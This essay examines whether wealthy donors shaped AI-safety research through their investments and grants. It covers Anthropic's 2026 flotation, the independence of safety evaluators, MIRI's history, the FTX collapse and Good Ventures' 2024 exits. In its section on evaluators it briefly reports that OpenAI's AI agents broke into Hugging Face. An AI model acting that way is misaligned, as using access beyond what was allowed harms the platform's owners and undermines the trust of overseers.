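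It is also hard for a grantmaker to separate merit from agreement. One of Zhang's readers suggested that an experienced effective altruist might judge a newcomer naive for not being confused about questions that experienced people find confusing, and then notice that everyone who isn't naive shares the confusion. A grantmaker who thought this way would sincerely report choosing the best people, and the record of grants would show a field full of able researchers who happened to agree.

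We can test whether funders select for ideas they like, even without seeing the applications they rejected, by looking at how they treat researchers they have already judged to be good. In medicine, the drug companies originally funded both Winkle and Morganroth. They cancelled Winkle's contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously.

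## Whether the priorities served the donors' financial interests

The drug companies that dropped Winkle had a product to protect. An AI-risk donor would have had a similar motive only if he owned something that gained value when people believed the researchers he paid. All four of the main donors invested in AI companies at some point. The dates of these investments matter as much as the amounts, because a stake acquired years after a donor's first gift does little to explain that gift.

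### What each donor owned, and when

| Donor | First dated funding for AI-risk work | AI investments | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Gifts to MIRI from December 2005 | DeepMind, about $2.25 million, soon after its founding in 2010 | Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and his fund's shares fetched about $164 million |
| Tallinn | Gifts to MIRI by December 2010 | Later rounds of DeepMind; Anthropic, May 2021 | About 1% of DeepMind at the sale; an observer's seat on Anthropic's board |
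| Moskovitz | Open Philanthropy's AI grants from 2015 | Vicarious, 2012; Anthropic, May 2021 | He moved the Anthropic stake to an unnamed non-profit in early 2025 |
| Bankman-Fried | FTX Future Fund grants from February 2022 | Anthropic, $500 million, announced April 2022 | FTX's administrators sold the shares in 2024 |

When Thiel first gave to MIRI, he had already bought a tenth of Facebook and started both the data-analysis company Palantir and the investment firm Founders Fund, according to the Wikipedia entry *Peter Thiel*. None of these companies was trying to build the kind of AI MIRI worried about, so he had no obvious way to profit from that concern. He also sold most of his Facebook shares too early to gain much from AI. *Peter Thiel Has Largely Sold All of His Facebook Stock* (Morris, 2019) reports that he had 63,550 left of the 44.7 million shares he held when the company went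 public in 2012.

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, is a harder case. Its founders got to pitch to Thiel through MIRI's Singularity Summit. According to Business Insider, co-founder Demis Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting and won Thiel over at a party by talking about chess. Thiel invested about $2.25 million. Company records cited in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* show that Founders Fund held 27% of the shares when Google bought the company, more than any one founder but less than the three combined. At the reported price of $600 million, the stake was worth about $164 million. Other reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million, and some of the proceeds would have belonged to the fund's other investors.

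Thiel's involvement with MIRI led to a profit, and his fund's proceeds were about 100 times what his foundation ever gave MIRI. But he could not have planned this in 2005, when DeepMind did not exist. He profited because the summit attracted people who thought superhuman AI was possible, and he would have profited just as much if none of them had thought it dangerous. His later trades look like those of an ordinary investor. Fortune (2026) reports that his hedge fund sold all its shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, about 40% of its portfolio, in the third quarter of 2025. He had stopped funding MIRI ten years earlier.

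Tallinn's investment fund skipped DeepMind's first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company, worth roughly $6 million at the sale. He has given MIRI nearly that much, directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His investment in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, matters far more. According to the website Neuron Makers, Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, which was announced on 28 May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. By then Tallinn had been warning about AI for at least ten years, so the investment cannot explain why he began. But it gives him a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, so his grants since 2021 deserve closer scrutiny than the earlier ones.

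Moskovitz is the only one of the four who clearly invested in AI before he funded work on its risks. In 2012, three years before Open Philanthropy's first AI grants, Good Ventures led a $15 million funding round for Vicarious, a start-up that hoped to build human-like intelligence. Vicarious never became a leading AI company, and the stake was tiny compared with his wealth, which Fortune (2025) put at $11.4 billion. Most of that came from Facebook. He also co-founded Asana, which sells software for planning office work and gains little from fear of AI.

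*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025 he and Tuna transferred their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a non-profit so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit.

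The transfer is good evidence that the couple were not trying to enrich themselves, at least by 2025, but it does less to remove the conflict of interest. They had held the shares for nearly four years while the grantmaker they fund was supporting work on AI policy. Outsiders cannot check whether the non-profit spends its money on AI safety, but if it does, that work will depend on Anthropic's share price.

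Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic and his largest gifts came so close together that their order is weak evidence of his motives. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, nearly four times what the Future Fund committed in its first four months. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers. That price covered about two thirds of the shares, and the administrators sold the rest later in 2024 for about $450 million. His main business was cryptocurrency, and warnings about AI gave people no reason to trade it. A reputation for generosity may have helped FTX, but donations to fight malaria would have built that reputation at least as well.

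Thiel and Tallinn were interested in AI risk or superhuman AI before they made their investments. Moskovitz gives a similar account of his Anthropic shares, telling the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". An investor embarrassed by the shares would have reason to say the same, but his account is supported by the couple's earlier giving, since they had by then been funding AI safety for six years, and by the choice of company, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI largely because they thought it careless.

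An investment can still affect a belief that came before it. Someone who owns part of Anthropic has a financial reason to favour the view that a careful company should build the dangerous technology over the view that nobody should. The donors' interests may therefore have influenced which remedies they supported, even if those interests had nothing to do with why the donors were worried.

### Whether fear sells AI

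Some critics see warnings about AI as a form of advertising, because saying that a machine might kill everybody implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful, and investors like powerful products. Sam Altman linked the danger to commercial opportunity in 2015, when he said that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

A donor who owned AI shares and thought this way would have paid for publicity, such as dramatic forecasts and startling demonstrations, and would have had little reason to pay for mathematical papers that almost no investor would read. The donors did fund some publicity. Coefficient Giving supports Epoch AI, whose charts of AI progress could excite investors as easily as they alarm safety researchers. But for years MIRI spent much of its money on abstract research, and Open Philanthropy later spent heavily on technical safety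 work, fellowships and training, which are poor ways to advertise a product.

The idea that fear sells AI is also hard to reconcile with the companies' behaviour, since most leaders of the firms with the most AI to sell played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been the exceptions, though Altman sounded less worried about extinction for some years as OpenAI grew.

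Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 provides a better test, because a prospectus is written to attract investors. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026) notes that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies have to disclose serious risks, so the warning may be there for legal reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger considerably (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Whoever drafted it apparently thought that dwelling on extinction would deter investors.

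The advertising story could still be right if Anthropic no longer needed to repeat the message. Altman and Amodei had both been issuing loud warnings in September, and everyone who followed the company knew its views. This explanation is hard to rule out, but Anthropic was also growing fast enough to find investors without frightening them. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

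The claim that fear of AI serves as advertising is more plausible for companies that have nothing to sell yet. DeepMind in 2010 and Anthropic in early 2021 could offer investors little except a conviction that AI would be enormously important, and an investor who already feared AI would have shared that conviction. In both cases, though, the donors were the audience for the advertising, since the founders wanted money from Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz.

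### Whether rules protect the leading firms

Strict rules can help a large company they appear to burden, because it can afford lawyers and safety testers and a new competitor may not be able to. According to this argument, donors who owned part of Anthropic paid people to talk about catastrophe so that governments would pass rules to keep its rivals out of the market.

An investor with that plan would have funded campaigns for licences, audits and reporting duties, especially requirements that Anthropic already met voluntarily, and avoided anyone who wanted to stop its next model. Part of the record fits this. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The grantmaker may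 think that protests do not work, or that they make the cause look foolish, but a refusal to fund a group that wants a halt is also what the critics would expect.

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI are weak evidence against Elmore's argument, even though Yudkowsky wants AI development stopped. The last large grant was in 2020, and he did not start his public campaign for a shutdown until 2023. The grants mainly supported an institute that did technical research. They show that Open Philanthropy tolerated unusual ideas about AI, but not that it was willing to fund a movement to stop AI development.

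Tallinn is a better counterexample. He had owned part of Anthropic for nearly two years when the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called for a pause in 2023. Moskovitz said more than he needed to when Anthropic went public, telling the *Times* that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down". A statement costs him much less than a grant to a group like Elmore's would, but an investor seeking the highest price for the shares would not have made it that day.

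The regulation story also assumes that leading firms want to be regulated, but most of them have fought it. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to impose binding safety rules on the most advanced AI. A sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. The center itself received nearly half its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. Money from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune was therefore supporting one side of the dispute while Meta, Facebook's parent company, was on the other.

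The argument that funding AI safety serves the donor's financial interests fits Anthropic best. It already publishes a safety policy and pays for testing, so new rules would cost it less than a rival that does neither. Its gifts to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, reached $40 million this year, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The AI investors behind Leading the Future raised about three times as much to fight such rules.

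It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's position is self-interested or sincere. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but that other measures to slow AI must cover the whole industry. A selfish company would say that, but so would a sincere one that expected a less careful competitor to overtake it if it slowed down alone.

Support for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously, would separate donors' sincere concern from their financial interest more clearly. More than 100 protesters called for such a ban outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A donor who held Anthropic shares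 and funded that campaign would be working against his own investment. A donor who paid only for audits would not be, however sincere he was.

### Fortunes made from AI itself

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried made their money elsewhere and then invested in AI. The donors who may soon replace them as the largest have their fortunes in AI shares. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company has also set up its own charitable fund and matches employees' share donations at up to three for one.

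| Source of future giving | Approximate value at $83 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Mostly within a year of the flotation, if they keep the pledge |

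The total is almost $250 billion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all causes since 2014.

Nearly all of the new money is in Anthropic stock, which creates a stronger financial interest than any of the older donors had. Based on the figures in Canelakes's report, each $1 change in the share price adds or removes about $3 billion of future giving, more than eight times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. A charity that expects some of this money has a reason to hope the shares rise, even if nobody at Anthropic contacts it.

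The sums are also less certain than they look, because the prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. Founders could also give away the money without giving up control. Sataua calculates that a founder could part with 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast the founders' joint vote, which is just over half the total. A founder who kept the pledge would have much less to gain financially from Anthropic's success, but could still want to be one of the few people directing the most important technology in the world, a desire Kunda would also count as a motive.

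Little of this money has moved, so it cannot have shaped the research people are debating today, but the expectation of it could have had an effect sooner. Transformer reports that effective altruists were discussing the windfall in December 2025, almost a year before the flotation, and that one planned to change the timing of his donations because of it. Pollard found charities preparing for it this autumn, including one that gives cash to poor households and another that studies wild animal welfare.

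Their preparations suggest that much of the money will go to causes other than AI. Amodei presented the founders' pledge as a response to extreme concentrations of wealth, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money. Transformer expects the donors to favour AI groups that test models, research alignment or design workable rules, and to give little to PauseAI and MIRI. This guess predates the flotation, but it is useful because the grants will show whether it was right. If the new donors support a ban on recursive self-improvement, it will be much harder to suspect them of funding only what suits their company.

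### Who pays the companies' examiners

The conflict is sharpest for organisations that judge whether AI companies are safe. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises a March 2026 essay describing a cycle in which effective altruism sends talented people to AI companies, the companies make them rich, and they donate to groups that evaluate those same companies. Groups whose conclusions the companies find acceptable then grow faster than the rest. The essay argues that nobody has to intend this. Holman and Bruner described the same selection in medicine, but here the donors would be the company's employees and investors.

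Anthropic recognised part of the problem in its safety policy of February 2026, which calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits most likely to do the reviewing. Karnofsky himself co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but also no mechanism to prevent such influence.

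Evaluators can be vulnerable even if no donor tries to influence them. Redwood Research, which relies heavily on Coefficient Giving, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. These figures exaggerate the fall, because non-profits often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, largely from savings. Even so, few organisations in that position would want to offend their main donor.

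In 2026 OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues from this case that independent scrutiny of AI is starting to depend on the value of AI companies. If the companies' shares fall, donors will have less to give. The companies would also be short of money and more tempted to cut corners on safety, so the outside examiners could lose their funding when they were most needed.

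Defenders can point to evaluators that have criticised their donors' investments. SaferAI, which scores twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, gets most of its money from Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. It has lowered Anthropic's score twice, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ in its July 2025 safety index.

Both bodies nevertheless ranked Anthropic first. A customer or regulator choosing between companies may care more about the ranking than the score, so low scores for every company would not hurt an Anthropic investor much. Anthropic may well deserve first place, since even many of its critics think it takes safety more seriously than its rivals do. But an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on how it calculates its ratings, and SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest.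 The best check would be for evaluators with no money from Tallinn or the AI companies to rank the same firms by their own methods.

METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI does take money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, MIRI and the research group FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees when Transformer wrote about them in March.

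Refusing the money does not make METR fully independent, because it also needs the companies' cooperation. It can test unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies allow it, and no law stops them from ending its access after a critical report.

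## What happened when donors left or changed their minds

Nobody can observe how METR would behave without needing the AI companies' permission to test their models, but several other groups have had to carry on without a donor they once relied on. Thiel stopped funding MIRI around 2015, Bankman-Fried's money disappeared within days in November 2022, and Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas in June 2024. If donors had been paying people to hold beliefs, those beliefs should have weakened once the money stopped. If donors had been choosing people who already held them, the recipients should have kept their views but lost some of their staff. None of the three departures was a clean test, because much else was changing at the time.

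### Thiel's complaint about MIRI

Thiel gave his account of the break in a talk at the Oxford Union in January 2023, part of which *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes. He remembered MIRI as an organisation that wanted technology to advance faster, with a little care. By 2015, he said, its people no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and the project had turned from transhumanism to something "Luddite" and become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp". He thought his suspicion was confirmed by a post Yudkowsky published on April Fool's Day 2022, which was seriously pessimistic despite the date. It announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy, on the grounds that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling AI and could only hope to die with slightly more dignity.

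MIRI's tax returns offer a check on this story, because they state the organisation's purpose. Timelines has collected the wording:

| From | MIRI's stated purpose | Place of building an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The whole purpose |
| 2007 | Develop a safe, stable AI that can modify itself, and foster a community of researchers | The first aim |
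| 2010 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology | Theory comes first |
| 2013 | Ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research, raising awareness and advice | Last on the list, and only "as necessary" |

The return for 2024, MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), still opens with the same words as the 2013 statement.

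Thiel is right that MIRI gave up on building an AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* said MIRI's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by creating the first AI to surpass humans. As late as 2008 its director of research, Ben Goertzel, was leading OpenCog, a project to write general AI software, with 11 interns paid through a Google scheme. MIRI then lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. At the end of 2012 MIRI sold the Singularity Summit, where Thiel had met DeepMind's founders. The following spring it announced that it would concentrate on mathematical research, so a donor who had signed up to help build a superhuman AI was now funding work on how one might be built safely.

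Thiel is wrong to suggest that MIRI's concern with danger came late. The word "friendly" was in its first mission statement, five years before his first recorded gift. Reason's 2008 profile of him said that MIRI's chief goal was to make sure that smarter-than-human machines would be friendly to people. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) described the mission as lowering the risks of creating AI. A strategic plan from 2011, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, included estimating the current size of those risks. Thiel kept giving for about four years after that.

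None of the four statements asks anyone to slow down, either. In its appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) says that until about 2022 it mainly did technical research meant to make it possible to build such machines without a catastrophe, and only then turned to raising the alarm. That was seven years after Thiel says he noticed the change. He may have noticed a gloomier mood early, or the later campaign may have shaped his memories of 2015.

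By then, Thiel could also support the building of advanced AI through OpenAI instead of MIRI. OpenAI launched in December 2015, and *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), an annotated podcast transcript, lists him among its founding investors.

### MIRI without Thiel

Losing Thiel did MIRI no visible harm. In the summer of 2015 it raised $631,957 from 263 donors, which Soares (2015), its new executive director, called its biggest fundraiser so far. MIRI doubled its core research team that year, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant the next year. The timing was lucky, because in January the Future of Life Institute had held a conference in Puerto Rico that Soares later described as the point at which leading academics began to take AI risk seriously, and Musk had just announced his $10 million donation. If Thiel had left in 2010, when he was supplying about half of MIRI's budget,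 the institute might not have survived.

MIRI's views did not drift towards those of Open Philanthropy, its next large funder. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was unconvinced that MIRI's approach was more valuable than other kinds of safety research. It gave much more in 2017, partly because a machine learning researcher it respected had reviewed one of MIRI's papers very positively. MIRI then grew more pessimistic than most of the people Open Philanthropy funded. By September 2025 Yudkowsky was calling for an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*.

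The idea outlasted the support of its first very rich patron, Thiel, and developed in a direction he disliked. This counts against the influence claim, at least for MIRI, since Thiel could not keep the institute enthusiastic about building AI even while he was paying for half of it, and so had little influence over the opinions of its founder, Yudkowsky. The adoption claim describes Thiel better, because he took up the hopeful part of Yudkowsky's message and gave up on the institute when the other part came to dominate.

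Thiel has since become an opponent. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he didn't like effective altruists but thought they were "winning the arguments", and he predicted that governments would regulate or outlaw AI as they had other technologies. He had some sympathy with the public, saying that if the industry's most positive story was that people were headed for the glue factory like horses, he would probably want to become a Luddite too.

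Thiel's tone was harsher a year later, in a series of private lectures on the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy. In the first, on 15 September 2025, he said that in this century the Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that in the second he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government to stop science. He repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026 and developed the theory in essays for a religious journal. In his telling, the legionnaires need not know whom they serve, and AI safety researchers are naive people who are helping to build the treaties and regulators that a future tyrant would need.

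Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that this Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses, such as Palantir. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but Lichtenberg also thinks the theology may be sincere, and Thiel has argued against regulation for decades. Thiel's view of AI gives him another reason to reject the warning. He has said AI is roughly as important as the internet was in the late 1990s, and nobody who believes that would want a world treaty to contain it, whatever shares they owned.

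### The end of the FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried left involuntarily. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Recipients who had already been paid could still lose the money, because administrators of a bankrupt American company can try to recover what it gave away before it failed. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to hand over about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

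The Future Fund and its scheme for letting outsiders make grants with its money both closed, but work on AI risk as a whole continued. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost funding to apply to it, though it raised its standards for longtermist grants, so it can't have funded all of them. The Center for AI Safety had support from both FTX and Open Philanthropy, and it published its statement on extinction six months after FTX collapsed. By 2025 philanthropists were giving the field about four times as much in a year as the Future Fund had committed in its first four months.

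This recovery owed a lot to events unrelated to donors. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Public interest in AI jumped, and governments began to fund safety research on a large scale. Without these events, the loss of the fund might have set the field back badly.

The collapse is more informative about beliefs, because it gave Bankman-Fried's friends and grantees strong reason to distance themselves from him and anything associated with him. Yet few of those who had worried about AI stopped worrying. Two members of the fund's small staff soon joined AI companies, Leopold Aschenbrenner on a safety team at OpenAI and Avital Balwit at Anthropic. Their careers were already tied to the subject, so these moves are only modest evidence that they would have believed the same things without his money.

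Longtermism suffered more, at least as a label. In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" but went on funding much the same work. The old name may have become embarrassing, or the grants may never have depended on the philosophy.

The best recipients to follow would be the incurious computer science professors Ahmed described. The money may have changed what they cared about if they kept working on AI safety after the grants ended, but it only paid for their time if they returned to their old subjects.

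FTX's collapse also left Good Ventures more exposed. Moskovitz later wrote that FTX's arrival had made the movement seem to be finally gaining several large funders, and that he became fixated on the lack of them again as soon as FTX was gone.

### What Good Ventures dropped

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It also said it would not enter new causes in the near term. Five percent of Open Philanthropy's 2024 total of about $650 million would be around $30 million.

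Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it would no longer fund. Open Philanthropy confirmed one example, research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration, which its staff had wanted to explore as a new area. People working in the affected fields reported that Good Ventures would also no longer fund work on wild animals and invertebrates, including farmed shrimp and insects. Oliver Habryka said the same of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation he leads, which runs the website LessWrong.

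The effects were much larger for recipients than for the donor. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and promotes research on wild animal welfare, had been getting $2 million a year from Open Philanthropy, which was half of its budget but about 0.3% of Open Philanthropy's giving. The grant ran until the middle of 2026, so the organisation had two years' notice. It expected to cut its annual spending by about 40%, from $4 million to $2.4 million, mostly by reducing its grants to academic researchers by 50% to 80%. It predicted that much less research would be done and fewer people would enter the field.

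Another technology donor, Jed McCaleb, finances the Navigation Fund, which made a non-binding commitment to support animal groups until the end of 2026, but only those that had been receiving regular grants for this work. Wild Animal Initiative expected about $1 million, enough to replace six months of Open Philanthropy's support. A wild animal welfare programme at New York University was to receive about $200,000 a year for a year and a half after its existing grant ran out. Wild Animal Initiative knew of no other funder that was both interested and able to give on Open Philanthropy's scale, and thought the Navigation Fund would probably stop supporting it by 2028.

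Rethink Priorities, a research group, also secured funding until the end of 2026 for its work on insects. It raised some replacement funding for its work on digital minds but received no long-term commitments.

### A choice that was not about quality

These exits are the clearest evidence in the funding record that a donor decides which ideas people get to develop. Critics who accuse a funder of favouring ideas that suit it usually have to guess how good the rejected proposals were. In this case, Good Ventures itself said that its decision was "not reflective of the value of their work" and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities for impact.

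Good Ventures said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, so nobody can attribute it to the judgement of expert grantmakers either. Alexander Berger confirmed that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy on the costs and benefits. When another forum user asked whether the staff could still fund whatever they thought most effective, Moskovitz agreed that they could not for the time being, because they had no other donor to fund those grants.

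The recipients kept their opinions. Wild Animal Initiative planned to pay fewer scientists to study wild animals, but it did not conclude that the animals matter less than it had thought. The selection claim predicts this, and it can happen much faster than in the simulations of drug research, which rely on gradual turnover.

The contrast with MIRI shows that the effect of losing a donor depends heavily on whether anyone else is willing to pay. Thiel's departure hardly mattered to MIRI in 2015 because other donors were arriving. Wild animal welfare had one other plausible large donor, and digital minds had none that was sure to stay. Moskovitz recognized this, writing that "my apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources". He offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board if that would help.

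### Moskovitz's explanation

Moskovitz spent hours answering critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is unusual for such a large donor. He gave several distinct reasons for the exits.

Moskovitz put the most stress on the demands on his attention. Good Ventures had said that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin". Moskovitz added that he put some energy into almost every cause, and that if he lacked conviction about one, he was using "a resource I consider finite". For example, he had thought for a long time about whether to fund the welfare of insects ahead of that of chickens, cows or pigs, and he still wasn't persuaded. He wrote that he had deferred to others "until it became too much". The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing, and he would rather hand those areas to someone who felt strongly about them.

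He was also concerned about reputation. He worried that research on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety was about machines waking up and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He also feared retribution for his political work. He objected to the online rationalist community around LessWrong, which he thought made room for fringe opinions by insisting on judging ideas separately from their associations. He wrote that he could not control the norms effective altruists chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it", and he did not want to discover that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed.

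Many readers concluded that the exits were about public relations. Moskovitz objected that this was too narrow, and withdrew an earlier comment that had encouraged this view. His objection is reasonable, since a person can refuse to pay for something out of conscience even if nobody would find out. But reputation and conscience are hard to separate when the public holds a donor responsible for everything his grantees do. He recalled that many people in San Francisco disliked him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he had not voted for Boudin. In 2019 he had funded a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin.

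For the same reason, he doubted that endowing an independent grantmaker would solve the problem. He had once suggested this, but Open Philanthropy's staff persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible anyway.

Habryka argued that the decision would do harm beyond the areas that lost money, because it would discourage people from thinking openly about strange but important questions. Moskovitz deferred to Habryka's impression of how people at Open Philanthropy felt and accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended one and would try to mitigate it. Neither of them measured the effect. If it was real, the 5% figure understates what the exits did, because it leaves out projects that people never proposed.

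Some animal advocates consider stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter among the most cost-effective ways to help animals. They argued that it found support only because effective altruists had been willing to take odd ideas seriously ten years earlier. A funder that avoids odd ideas today may not realize for another ten years what it has missed.

### The partial reversal, and the question of profit

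On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider grants on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy and a few smaller subjects, including research on the broad course of the future. The announcement did not mention wild animals or invertebrates. Open Philanthropy played down the change because by then it was working with more donors who could fund such projects.

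The arguments for studying digital minds had changed little in sixteen months, but the subject had become more respectable. Anthropic had announced a research programme on the welfare of AI models in April 2025. A donor worried about looking foolish would have had less reason to worry by October, so the reversal fits the reputational explanation fairly well. But the donor may also have had time to think, or may have seen AI systems improving and decided the work was more urgent.

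Someone looking for a profit motive could point to different dates. Moskovitz and Tuna still owned their Anthropic shares in June 2024, gave them away in early 2025, and became willing to fund research on digital minds later that year. If people came to believe that AI systems had interests of their own, AI companies might face expensive restrictions on training and using those systems, so an investor could prefer that nobody study the question.

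But this would explain only one of the exits. Ending research on wild birds or the slaughter of shrimp does not raise the value of anyone's AI shares. Anthropic did not seem to consider research on digital minds a threat, since it was funding some. Moskovitz said he worried that work on digital minds would make warnings about AI less credible, and credible warnings threaten an AI company's profits more than a few philosophers writing about machine consciousness do.

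His later giving suggests the same thing. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported a $10 million gift from Moskovitz. MIRI needed the money because its first fundraiser in six years had raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. By then MIRI was mainly campaigning against the race to build superintelligence, the business Anthropic is in. Moskovitz no longer stood to lose personally if Anthropic's shares fell, so the gift was less of a sacrifice than it would have been two years earlier. It could still reduce the value of the stake he and Tuna had given to charity, and it is hard to see how he could gain from it financially.

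The exits also don't fit critics' descriptions of technology donors. Gebru, Torres and Crary describe rich men who prefer science fiction to present problems. In 2024 Good Ventures refused to fund research on conscious machines, probably the most science-fictional subject Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed, and continued to fund malaria prevention and chicken welfare. Moskovitz has a lot of power over which ideas people pursue, and in this case he used it to make the causes he funds more conventional.

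## Whether funded researchers could disagree with their funders

The charge that donors bought conclusions depends on their having controlled what researchers concluded while paying them. That is different from the power to end research by withdrawing funding, as Good Ventures could do to most research on farmed shrimp. If the charge is right, people living on longtermist money should seldom have argued that AI risk is exaggerated or that the far future matters less than longtermists think. Some did argue this, and two funders offered prizes for doing it well. However, two other researchers reported that they lost friends and collaborators over their criticism, and that colleagues feared they would lose funding too.

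### A critic at the Global Priorities Institute

David Thorstad worked from July 2020 to August 2023 at the Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy had funded since 2018. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He was evidently free to reach his own conclusions. He admired the movement's work on poverty and global health but thought the turn to longtermism had less evidence behind it, and he wrote papers criticizing it.

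In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that the more dangerous longtermists think the world is, the less value they should expect from making it safer. Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of four centuries if r is 20%, and of nearly a thousand centuries if r is 0.1%.

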